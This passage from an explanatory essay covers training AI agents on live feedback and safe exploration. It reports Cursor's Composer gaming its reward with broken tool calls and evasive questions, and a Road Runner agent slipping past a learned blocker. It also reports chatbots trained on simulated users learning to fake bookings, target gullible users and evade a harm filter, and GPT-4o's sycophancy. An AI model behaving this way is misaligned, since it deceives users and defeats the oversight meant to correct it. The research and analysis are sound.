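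A falling complaint rate is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose 10% of an agent's answers are wrong and half of the affected users notice and complain, for a complaint rate of 5%. A new version is wrong 12% of the time, but its explanations are so smooth that only a third of the affected users notice. Complaints fall to 4%, so the agent appears to have improved even though it is wrong more often. Cursor's other measure, whether edits survive, is a useful check because it doesn't require users to write a message, though code can also survive because nobody has read it.

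### When the reaction comes hours later

Tab gets feedback within seconds. In March 2026, Composer usually got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expected the wait to grow as agents took on longer background jobs, perhaps returning to the user only every few hours. They think this feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of one edit.

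Longer jobs also do not fit well with the five-hour cycle. If an agent works for six hours, Cursor may have released a new checkpoint before the user sees the result, so the user would be reacting to the work of an older policy. Cursor would then have to update less often or accept partly outdated data.

It is also hard to tell from a verdict on six hours of work which decision caused a problem. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error message and carries on. In an attempt with hundreds of tool calls, that one mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor's solution, which resembles the hindsight method, inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities. Training then moves the model towards those new probabilities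 for that turn only. Because the hints come from Cursor and not from users, this method can locate only mistakes that the company already knows how to recognise.

Later models made more use of recorded sessions. Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, on data that included trillions of tokens from real sessions between developers and agents. A company can learn from such records without updating a live system, which avoids the risks of a five-hour loop, but the records are out of date by the time the new model is released. For Grok 4.7, Cursor gave more weight in reinforcement learning to problems that take many hours.

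SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of November 2026. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the company kept the agent software that had made Cursor popular. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes agents working in parallel and sees verification becoming the main bottleneck in software development. That would weaken the signals Composer learned from. A programmer who reviews one edit at a time will delete most of the bad ones, but one running several agents may keep a change for weeks before finding out it was wrong.

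## Preventing accidents while the agent explores

An agent needs experience to learn what is dangerous, but some of that experience is too harmful to collect. Researchers call this the safe exploration problem. Companies can let a coding assistant learn from live use partly because programmers can undo most of its mistakes, but nobody can undo a collision. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that an agent without prior knowledge avoids a dangerous action only after it has tried that action, or a similar one, and experienced the result. For example, a delivery robot that has never driven off a kerb has no data from which to learn that it shouldn't.

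The agent can start from a policy that imitates careful people, which makes its first attempts much safer. But Saunders and colleagues warn that any departure from what the people did can be unsafe, and that later reinforcement learning can introduce new dangerous behaviour.

### Poor actions and unacceptable ones

Agents need to make mistakes to learn, so Saunders and colleagues separate poor actions from *catastrophic* ones, which a human overseer would find unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, but it must not hit a pedestrian. They leave the overseer to decide what counts as catastrophic and give no formula for it. The harm need not be physical. One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that repeated thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down.

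How much a person watching the agent can prevent depends on when the danger begins. Some catastrophes are *locally avoidable*, meaning that a change of course just beforehand can prevent them. For example, a driver heading for a parked van can still brake. Other dangers begin much earlier. If a car enters an icy bend too fast, no steering can save it by the time the barrier comes into view. In the video game Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle.

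Even locally avoidable dangers can leave very little time to intervene. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a way of training self-driving cars in which an expert controller takes over when a short simulation predicts trouble that a new plan could still avoid. In the CARLA driving simulator, the car still hit the road user that had triggered the takeover in 11.1% of cases. Taking over earlier brought no clear improvement, but taking over 0.3 seconds later raised the figure to 28.0%. The 0.2 to 0.8 seconds that MacGlashan and colleagues allowed for a trainer's reaction would use up most or all of that 0.3-second margin.

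### A person who blocks actions, and a network that replaces them

Saunders and colleagues tried to train agents without a single catastrophe. Their method, HIRL (human intervention reinforcement learning), puts a person between the agent and its environment:

1. In state s, the agent proposes an action a, and the person sees it before it takes effect.
2. If the action looks catastrophic, the person blocks it. The system carries out a safe action instead and gives the agent a penalty in place of the usual reward.
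3. The system stores every state and proposed action, with a label that records whether the person blocked it.
4. After 4.5 hours, the researchers pause the game and train a *blocker*, a neural network that imitates the person's decisions.
5. The blocker takes over from the person and checks every action from then on, however good the agent becomes.

The game runs slowly while the person watches, then at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. Unlike the takeovers that teach a robot a skill, a block only has to prevent harm, so the person doesn't need to play well. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe blocking as strong negative feedback without any praise.

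If the blocker stops a harmless action, the agent learns more slowly, but if it lets a dangerous one through, there is a catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a very low threshold, at which the blocker stops many harmless actions, and raising it until the agent can learn the game.

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers designated certain outcomes as catastrophic: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. All three are locally avoidable, which makes them the easiest kind for a blocker to prevent.

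Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, HIRL reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000 but did not meet the goal of eliminating them.

The Pong blocker also worked for agents that had played no part in its training. The researchers tried it with different network designs, a different learning algorithm, and an agent that they had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game. For a danger this simple, developers could train a blocker once and reuse it.

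### Why large penalties were not enough

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a large penalty could teach agents to avoid danger without a permanent blocker. The agents had the same initial period of human blocking, then received only a penalty for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. Catastrophes became much rarer but never stopped.

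To find out why, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent still attempted the forbidden move, with the blocker there to stop it. They tested the agent with and without further learning, and with and without randomness in its choices. The table shows attempted catastrophes per episode.

| How the agent chooses | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to its policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
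| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent was still learning, so chance was not the main cause. The researchers blame *catastrophic forgetting*. Once an agent avoids a danger, its new experience contains no examples of it, and updating the network for other situations can undo what the agent learned about the danger. After the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. When the probability is high, the agent soon tries the action again and has to relearn to avoid it.

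This Pong agent learned only from recent play. A replay buffer containing old accidents might slow the forgetting, but the paper has no good test of this. The Space Invaders agent had such a buffer and also kept causing catastrophes, but its software capped every penalty at −1, which was too small to outweigh the reward it gained by causing them. A permanent blocker works whether or not the agent remembers the danger.

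### How the agent got past the blocker

In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level. Agents score more there than on the second level, which takes them a long time to learn, so training favours well-timed deaths. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. That position looks different from the rest of the game, so the blocker probably failed to detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

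The blocker had learned from the states that a beginner visits, but a more experienced agent visits different ones. This distribution shift alone would cause some errors. The agent also earned reward from these errors, so training kept steering it towards whatever the blocker failed to recognise.

The researchers then searched the blocker's 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the blocker. This cut deaths from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, which is a strong reason to check such labels before relying on them. Saunders and colleagues also suggest bringing the person back for further sessions as the agent's behaviour changes.

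### The cost of watching

They estimate the time a person has to spend supervising as

C = t × ρ × N

The total time the person must spend is t × N × ρ, where t is the time they need for each observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples needed to train the blocker, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one. In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours.

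After the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with such a careful agent, the person would have needed about 110 days without a break to teach the blocker one simple rule. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which players can fall off ledges in many different rooms, an agent of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all those rooms, and a person would have needed at least a year to watch it.

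A blocker is therefore harder to train on a careful agent than on a reckless one, because a careful agent rarely does the things the blocker has to stop. Robots that start from a good pretrained policy have this problem. Saunders and colleagues propose looking for dangers deliberately, for instance with an agent that has practised finding them in simulation. They also propose calling the person only in unfamiliar states, as ThriftyDAgger does, but then the software that decides when to call must never miss a new danger.

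Robots now learn from far less experience than these Atari agents did. HIL-SERL learns its USB task in two and a half hours, so an operator can watch all of the training. Constant watching is still impractical for a fleet that keeps learning for months.

### Setting a limit on accidents

*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives the agent a cost as well as a reward at each step, for example a cost of 1 for every collision. Training then has to

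maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected total cost and d is the limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) and *SHAPO* (2026) both describe the usual way of solving this, which turns the limit into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier λ, much as SiLRI does with its limit on departures from human behaviour:

maximise J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

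The multiplier is the price of a unit of cost. *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) updates it with

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_c − d))

where η sets the size of each change. Suppose the limit is 0.1 collisions per attempt, the recent average is 0.5 and η is 2. Then λ rises by 0.8, so each collision costs the agent 0.8 more reward than before. If the average later falls to 0.05, λ drops by 0.1 and collisions become slightly cheaper again.

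Developers need only a way to detect accidents and a numerical limit on them, with no model of the environment. However, these algorithms give little protection during training. The penalty rises only after collisions have happened, and Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that the algorithms ensure safety only once they have converged. If the environment changes, the agent again has accidents before the penalty adjusts. The limit also applies to an average, so d = 0.1 permits a collision in one attempt out of ten.

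Some newer methods keep to the limit while the agent is still learning. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give the agent a fallback policy that is safe but performs poorly. Before each step t, their system, SOOPER, checks that

cost so far + γᵗ · Q_c(s, a) < d

Here Q_c(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes action a and then the fallback policy takes over. If the check fails, the fallback policy acts immediately. For example, with a budget of 5, 2 already used and no discount, an action with an estimated further cost of 2.5 passes and one with an estimate of 3.5 fails. The estimate includes a penalty wherever the system's learned model of the environment is uncertain, so unfamiliar actions have high estimated costs until the agent has collected data nearby.

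Vignola and colleagues instead generate many versions of the environment that are plausible given what they know, and accept a policy only if it stays within the limit in every version.

Both groups prove that, with high probability, the agent keeps within its budget in every episode. To prove this, they have to assume known bounds on how irregular the environment's behaviour can be, and a starting policy that is safe in every plausible version of the environment. Vignola and colleagues argue that some such assumption is unavoidable, because nobody can certify a policy as safe while knowing nothing about the environment. The proofs also assume that the environment's dynamics stay the same, but as a car's tyres wear, its behaviour can drift outside the range that the calculations cover. The experiments on real cars used groups of neural networks in place of exact uncertainty estimates, so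 the guarantees apply only loosely there.

Staying safe throughout can also prevent the agent from reaching the best policy. Vignola and colleagues' guarantee of near-optimal performance covers only policies the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. For example, a robot might be able to carry a full tray either slowly or in one fast swing, but spill it at every speed in between. If it started out slow, it would never get to the fast swing.

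### Checking actions against a model

A *shield* also blocks actions before they happen, but it calculates their risk from a model of the environment instead of imitating a person. In the version that Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use, an action a in state s passes if

P(safe for the next h steps after taking a in s) ≥ 1 − θ

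The calculation assumes that the agent will take the safest available actions afterwards. θ is the risk that the engineers accept. When no action passes, the shield allows the safest one and any that are nearly as safe. If its model is right, a shield can prevent accidents that would be unavoidable at the last moment, because it looks h steps ahead.

A traditional shield requires the probability of every possible change from one state to another. Brorholt and colleagues' method requires only a finite list of states, the possible changes between them and which states are unsafe. It estimates the probabilities while the agent explores, starting with wide ranges. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the top of the range and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the bottom and allows it. The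 robust shield may block so much that the agent never collects the data needed to narrow the range. The optimistic shield lets the agent collect that data by taking actions that may exceed the limit.

The shield also doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken. If θ is 1% and the agent takes the full 1% risk in each of 100 successive stretches, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

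Worst-case calculations can handle moving opponents as well as chance. In one of the small grid worlds in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an adversary tries to catch the agent. The shield assumes that the adversary will make the most dangerous moves it can, so the agent doesn't have to get caught to learn to keep away. This works because the model lists every move the adversary can make, and no such list exists for a toddler in a kitchen.

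Brorholt and colleagues assume a static environment. They cite other shields that adapt when conditions change, but those need access to the equations that govern the environment. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) offers a shield that keeps the agent from reaching any unsafe state, as long as the environment is compatible with the shield's specification. This type of guarantee can still hold if friction changes within the range that engineers allowed for, but not if the robot meets a kind of obstacle they left out of the model. It is also poorly suited to robots that work from camera images, because engineers can seldom turn those images into a reliable list of states.

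### Learning a way back to safety

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for tasks where nobody can write down such a model. One of the paper's examples is a robot taking a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot tips the carton over, somebody has to clean up and put the carton back before learning can continue.

Their method trains two policies. The task policy pursues only the reward, and the recovery policy only tries to reduce risk. A *safety critic* decides which one acts. It learns to estimate

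Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · Q_risk(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if the agent has just broken a safety rule and 0 otherwise. The result is the probability of a future violation, with distant violations counting for less. If Q_risk for the task policy's action is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. With γ_risk = 0.9, a certain violation five steps away gives a value of 0.59, and one 20 steps away gives 0.12. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore bring in the recovery policy about 11 steps before a certain violation.

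When the recovery policy acts, the system records the outcome as if the task policy's proposed action had caused it. Otherwise, the task policy would not learn that its risky proposals don't advance the task, and would keep making them.

The critic needs examples of violations before training starts. People can stage these under controlled conditions, or take them from the robot's earlier work on other tasks. In six simulated tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that their method traded off violations and successes 2 to 20 times as efficiently as the next best method. On a physical robot avoiding obstacles by camera, it was three times as efficient. These figures measure violations relative to successes, so they don't show that the method eliminated violations.

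Protection depends on whether the critic's estimates are accurate and whether the recovery policy can reduce the danger. Both the critic and the policy keep learning, so they can adapt when the environment changes, but the critic may be unable to predict a new kind of accident until the robot has had one.

### Limits in the robot's controller

Engineers can also cap the robot's force and speed in the controller between the policy and the motors, as Luo and colleagues did for their USB task. Suppose an arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, and the controller keeps its target position within 1 cm of its actual position. Whatever the policy does, the arm can then press on a fixed object with a steady force of at most about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. A speed limit matters even more in a collision, because halving the arm's speed cuts its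 kinetic energy to a quarter.

Controllers can make an arm give way when somebody pushes it, too. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (2026) gives the standard rule:

M·ẍ + D·ẋ + K·x = F

F is the force of the push, x is how far the arm yields, and ẋ and ẍ are the speed and acceleration of that movement. The designer chooses M, D and K, and higher values make the arm feel heavier, more sluggish and stiffer, respectively. With K at 500 newtons per metre, a steady push of 10 newtons moves the arm 2 cm.

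To set such limits, engineers have to know the robot's mechanics and how much force is acceptable. Of all the safeguards here, these limits work best in a changing environment, because they depend mainly on the robot and not on a prediction about its surroundings. However, they cover only some dangers. A slow, gentle arm can still tip hot coffee over someone, and a force that is harmless from a padded gripper is dangerous from a knife. Position limits can help prevent some of these accidents. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* uses simple geometric rules to keep exploration safe instead of constrained learning or shields, which it reports often need special hardware and several coordinated robots.

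Safeguards used together may not fail independently. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* argues that people adapt to a robot, which undermines several methods at once. For instance, if engineers train a policy and calibrate its safety filter on recordings of the same cautious volunteers, both may fail with a user who has come to trust the robot and leans in closer. The survey suggests measuring whether such failures coincide, and reports no known attempts to do so.

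### How little a clean record proves

Evidence that a safeguard works often consists of a period without accidents. If the true probability of an accident is p, the chance of getting through N independent trials without one is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest accident rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

If an agent completes n trials without an accident, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its accident rate is about 3/n. By the same calculation, HIL-SERL's hundred successes in a row give an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate. Lowering the bound on accidents to one in 100,000 takes 300,000 trials without an accident. The approximation works for more than about 30 trials. For five trials, the exact bound is 45%.

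Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups. If a robot completes 1,000 trials without an accident, but only 40 of them in dim light, the upper bound on its accident rate is 0.3% overall and 7.5% in dim light. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, since a trial that records only broken equipment will leave out bruises and near misses.

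Judging an agent's safety from its record is even harder while the agent is still learning. Successive moments of one drive are not independent trials, and after an update, the earlier record describes a policy the agent no longer uses. A fixed safeguard such as a blocker can build up a record across many updates, but only while the agent keeps meeting similar situations. The early Road Runner blocker had a good record for 16 million frames.

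### Trials on real robots and vehicles

Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both tested their methods on a remote-controlled race car that acts 60 times a second and has to reach a goal behind tyre obstacles. Wendl et al.'s method, SOOPER, started with a policy from a simulator and roughly doubled its reward while staying within its cost budget throughout learning. Vignola et al. started with recordings of real drives and also report that the car stayed safe throughout. A version that relied on the average of its estimates, instead of satisfying all of them, had higher costs.

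These are costs, not counts of collisions. In the experiment by Vignola and colleagues, the cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions, so the car could have brushed a tyre and stayed within the limit. The two experiments also had only five and three training runs. Even if every run stayed within its limit, the true share of runs that exceed it could be as high as 45% with five runs and 63% with three. The trials show that the methods can work on fast hardware with delayed sensors, which is an advance on simulation, but so few runs can't confirm the high probabilities in the proofs.

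*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the dangerous part of a vision-language-action model's learning into a *world model*, a learned simulator where accidents do no harm. The researchers then tested the policy on real robot arms in five tasks with obstacles. On average, it completed the task in 76% of attempts and did so safely in 70%. About one in 13 successes therefore involved a safety violation, and there may have been further violations in failed attempts. SafeDojo had the best results of the methods compared, but the researchers urge caution because they ran few trials.

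Cars can carry a safety driver, who takes over when the policy makes a mistake. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one to train a driving policy in a simulator with an extension of PVP, the method that sets the values of human and overridden actions directly. Training with a safety driver led to about 32 collisions over 50,000 steps. A standard method without one led to about 7,900 collisions over a million steps, or about 12 times as many per step. A person driving alone for all 50,000 steps still had 23 collisions.

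They then trained a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among ordinary pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. The policy started untrained and made ten decisions a second for 100,000 steps, or about 2.8 hours. For the first 10,000 steps, it acted almost at random and the driver often had to step in. Takeovers then became less frequent, but became more frequent again at around 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced more complex traffic. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete its route without help.

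Li and colleagues report the takeover rate on the real roads but no count of accidents or near misses. If there were no accidents in those 2.8 hours, the same reasoning puts the upper bound on the accident rate at 3/2.8, or about one an hour. That bound applies to the vehicle and its driver together, and nobody tested what the policy would have done if the driver had not stepped in. Showing that together they have fewer than one accident in 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 accident-free hours.

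Takeovers are common enough to measure in an afternoon, so they show progress much sooner than accidents do. But the rate can also fall because the driver is tired or trusts the car more. Takeover counts also include only the dangers that the driver noticed, and a car that enters every bend slightly too fast may give the driver no reason to intervene until the road is wet.

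## Agents and users that exploit the feedback

Safety drivers take over and users complain only when they notice something wrong. An agent that learns from these reactions can therefore earn more reward either by doing the job better or by changing what people notice and believe. The training algorithm receives only the reaction, so it strengthens whichever behavior works, and the second is often easier. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent raises the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted.

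### Two loopholes in Composer's reward

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking that Cursor ran into while training its coding agent, Composer, on live use. Composer works through tool calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out. Invalid calls can't run, and Cursor originally discarded every example that contained one. This made an invalid call more rewarding than a failed attempt.

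If a good result earns +1 and a bad one −1, a real attempt at a task where Composer succeeds 30% of the time has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. An attempt with a broken call drops out of the data and receives no penalty. Each failure made real attempts at such tasks less likely but did not discourage broken calls, so Composer learned to send them when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and counting them as negative.

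Composer exploited the other loophole by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants some questions, because requests are often ambiguous, but the reward had no point at which asking another question became worse than making a risky edit. Cursor had deliberately set a threshold below which Tab should stay silent, but it hadn't set one for Composer's questions. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward function. Jackson and colleagues don't give the new formula.

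Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done, so each attempted hack amounts to a bug report. This is plausible for faults that users notice. A programmer can see that the agent has asked a fourth question and written no code, but may not see that it has hidden an error message instead of fixing the error. Even for the excessive questions, Cursor says its own monitoring caught the problem and doesn't mention user complaints. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. But both of Cursor's measures, surviving edits and dissatisfied replies, can look good when a fault is hidden.

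### What simulated users taught a chatbot

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this can go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and repeated the following cycle:

1. The model talks to simulated users, played by another language model.
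2. The simulated users rate its replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up, and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. Training makes the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second group less likely. The new model then starts again at step 1.

The researchers continued until the ratings stopped rising. They did this in four settings.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned |
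|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A problem such as gambling, drinking or violence | To encourage the behaviour |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | To hide that the booking had failed |
| Advice on an action | Doubts about trying something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

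Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In a therapy-style conversation, one trained model told a fictional pharmacist with a gambling habit that taking medicine from work to sell was only borrowing.

The booking setting shows the incentive most clearly. The booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error and high ratings when it said that the booking had gone through, because they rated the conversation before they could find out that it hadn't. The model couldn't repair the tool and could only improve the user's impression, so it learned to confirm bookings that didn't exist. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

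### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy talk experiment with a population in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model received a short profile of each user, which described the manipulable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Since its replies could depend on the profile, harming one group did not reduce its reward from the other.

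The model also learned to target manipulable users when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were manipulable, and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for manipulable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful. When the profiles and opening messages gave no clue, the model worked out whom to target during the conversation, though less accurately. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and 20% of those with others.

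The way the researchers selected examples may have amplified the minority's influence. If they took the top sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations across all users, a 2% minority that gave the highest ratings could supply nearly a third of the positive examples. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users could have a similar effect, because few people leave them and those who do may be unusual.

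### Why filters and safety data sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed examples from two public safety datasets into each round of training. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data, the model remained almost as harmful in therapy conversations, but it did better on public tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language. This is probably because the safety examples resembled the tests more than they resembled the therapy conversations, where encouragement still earned higher ratings. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

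The other remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove it from training if the model's behaviour looked harmful. This filter often helped, but no version tested was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from learning to report false bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was worse at recognising. In therapy talk and politics, the filter could recognise the harmful behaviour, but some of it still developed from borderline conversations it let through. The blocker in Road Runner failed in much the same way.

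Reading the model's reasoning may not help either. When the researchers let a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Harm to a small group is also easy to miss in an audit. If it reaches 2% of conversations and a perfect auditor reads 100 at random, the chance of finding nothing is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The auditor would have to read 149 conversations to cut the chance of finding no harmful ones to 5%. An auditor who recognised only half of the harmful conversations would find none in a sample of 100 about 37% of the time. If the harm reached one conversation in 1,000, even an auditor who recognised every harmful conversation would find none in a sample of 100 about 90% of the time, and would have to read about 3,000 to cut that chance to 5%.

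Auditing the right group takes much less work. If harm occurs in 20% of conversations with one kind of user, checking 14 conversations with such users is enough to bring the chance of missing it below the same 5%. But the auditor has to know which users to look at, and the experiment with favourite colours showed that the group may not be obvious.

### How real users compare with simulated ones

The experiments can be criticised for using only simulated users, whom the researchers instructed to reward harmful replies. The researchers concede that a booking tool that always fails and a setting where harmful actions lead to better ratings are both unrealistic. They reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to measure how often it does, and that only a small minority of real users would need to give such feedback for the 2% result to apply. They also found similar behaviour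 in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. An experiment on real vulnerable people would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

That is a fair defence of a demonstration, but it doesn't show whether real users reward harmful replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. For example, some users asked for complete scripts for messages to a partner and seemed to send them unchanged. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000.

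The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's suggestions and regretted it. This supports the idea that people reward some harmful replies, at least until they notice the harm. However, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

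Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a conventional reward model, trained to value honesty and harmlessness, would favour harmful answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such answers, sampled up to 32 answers to each and selected the one the reward model preferred. Choosing from more answers didn't reduce the rate of harmful ones or raise it much. Such a reward model therefore seems safer than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it didn't remove the harmful behaviour.

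*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence about training on real reactions. The researchers work at Meta, whose chatbot lets users put a heart on a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained a chatbot on these predictions and on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions in a live test, each on at least a million prompts.

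| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, and the model learned to say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes did so turn after turn while the user was still trying to talk to it. Per million replies, this version earned about 280 more hearts than the baseline and said "bye" about 21,000 more times. Not all of the extra hearts came from the goodbyes, since the replies also became more cheerful, which users may have liked.

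Repeated goodbyes are far less harmful than encouraging an addiction, but the study shows with real users that training can reinforce something that merely accompanies approval. The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates of potential harm in personal conversations, such as those about relationships. Neither study tested whether training on reactions makes those conversations more harmful.

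### GPT-4o in April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a well-known public case of a feedback signal going wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

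A modest change in weights can make training favour flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.8. With a weight of 20% on thumbs, the honest reply has the higher combined score, 0.74 to 0.72. At 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.73 to 0.71, and training then pushes towards flattery in every similar conversation.

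The new model generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, but none of the tests the company required before a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among their measures, and the company had just trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings.

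Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone gave a more specific warning. The team objected that the new version, known internally as HH, was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and staff set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. For this report, Hill, Valentino-DeVries and The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about tone and style. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to users' positive reactions than to its testers' unease.

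OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. When one asked about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI writes that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

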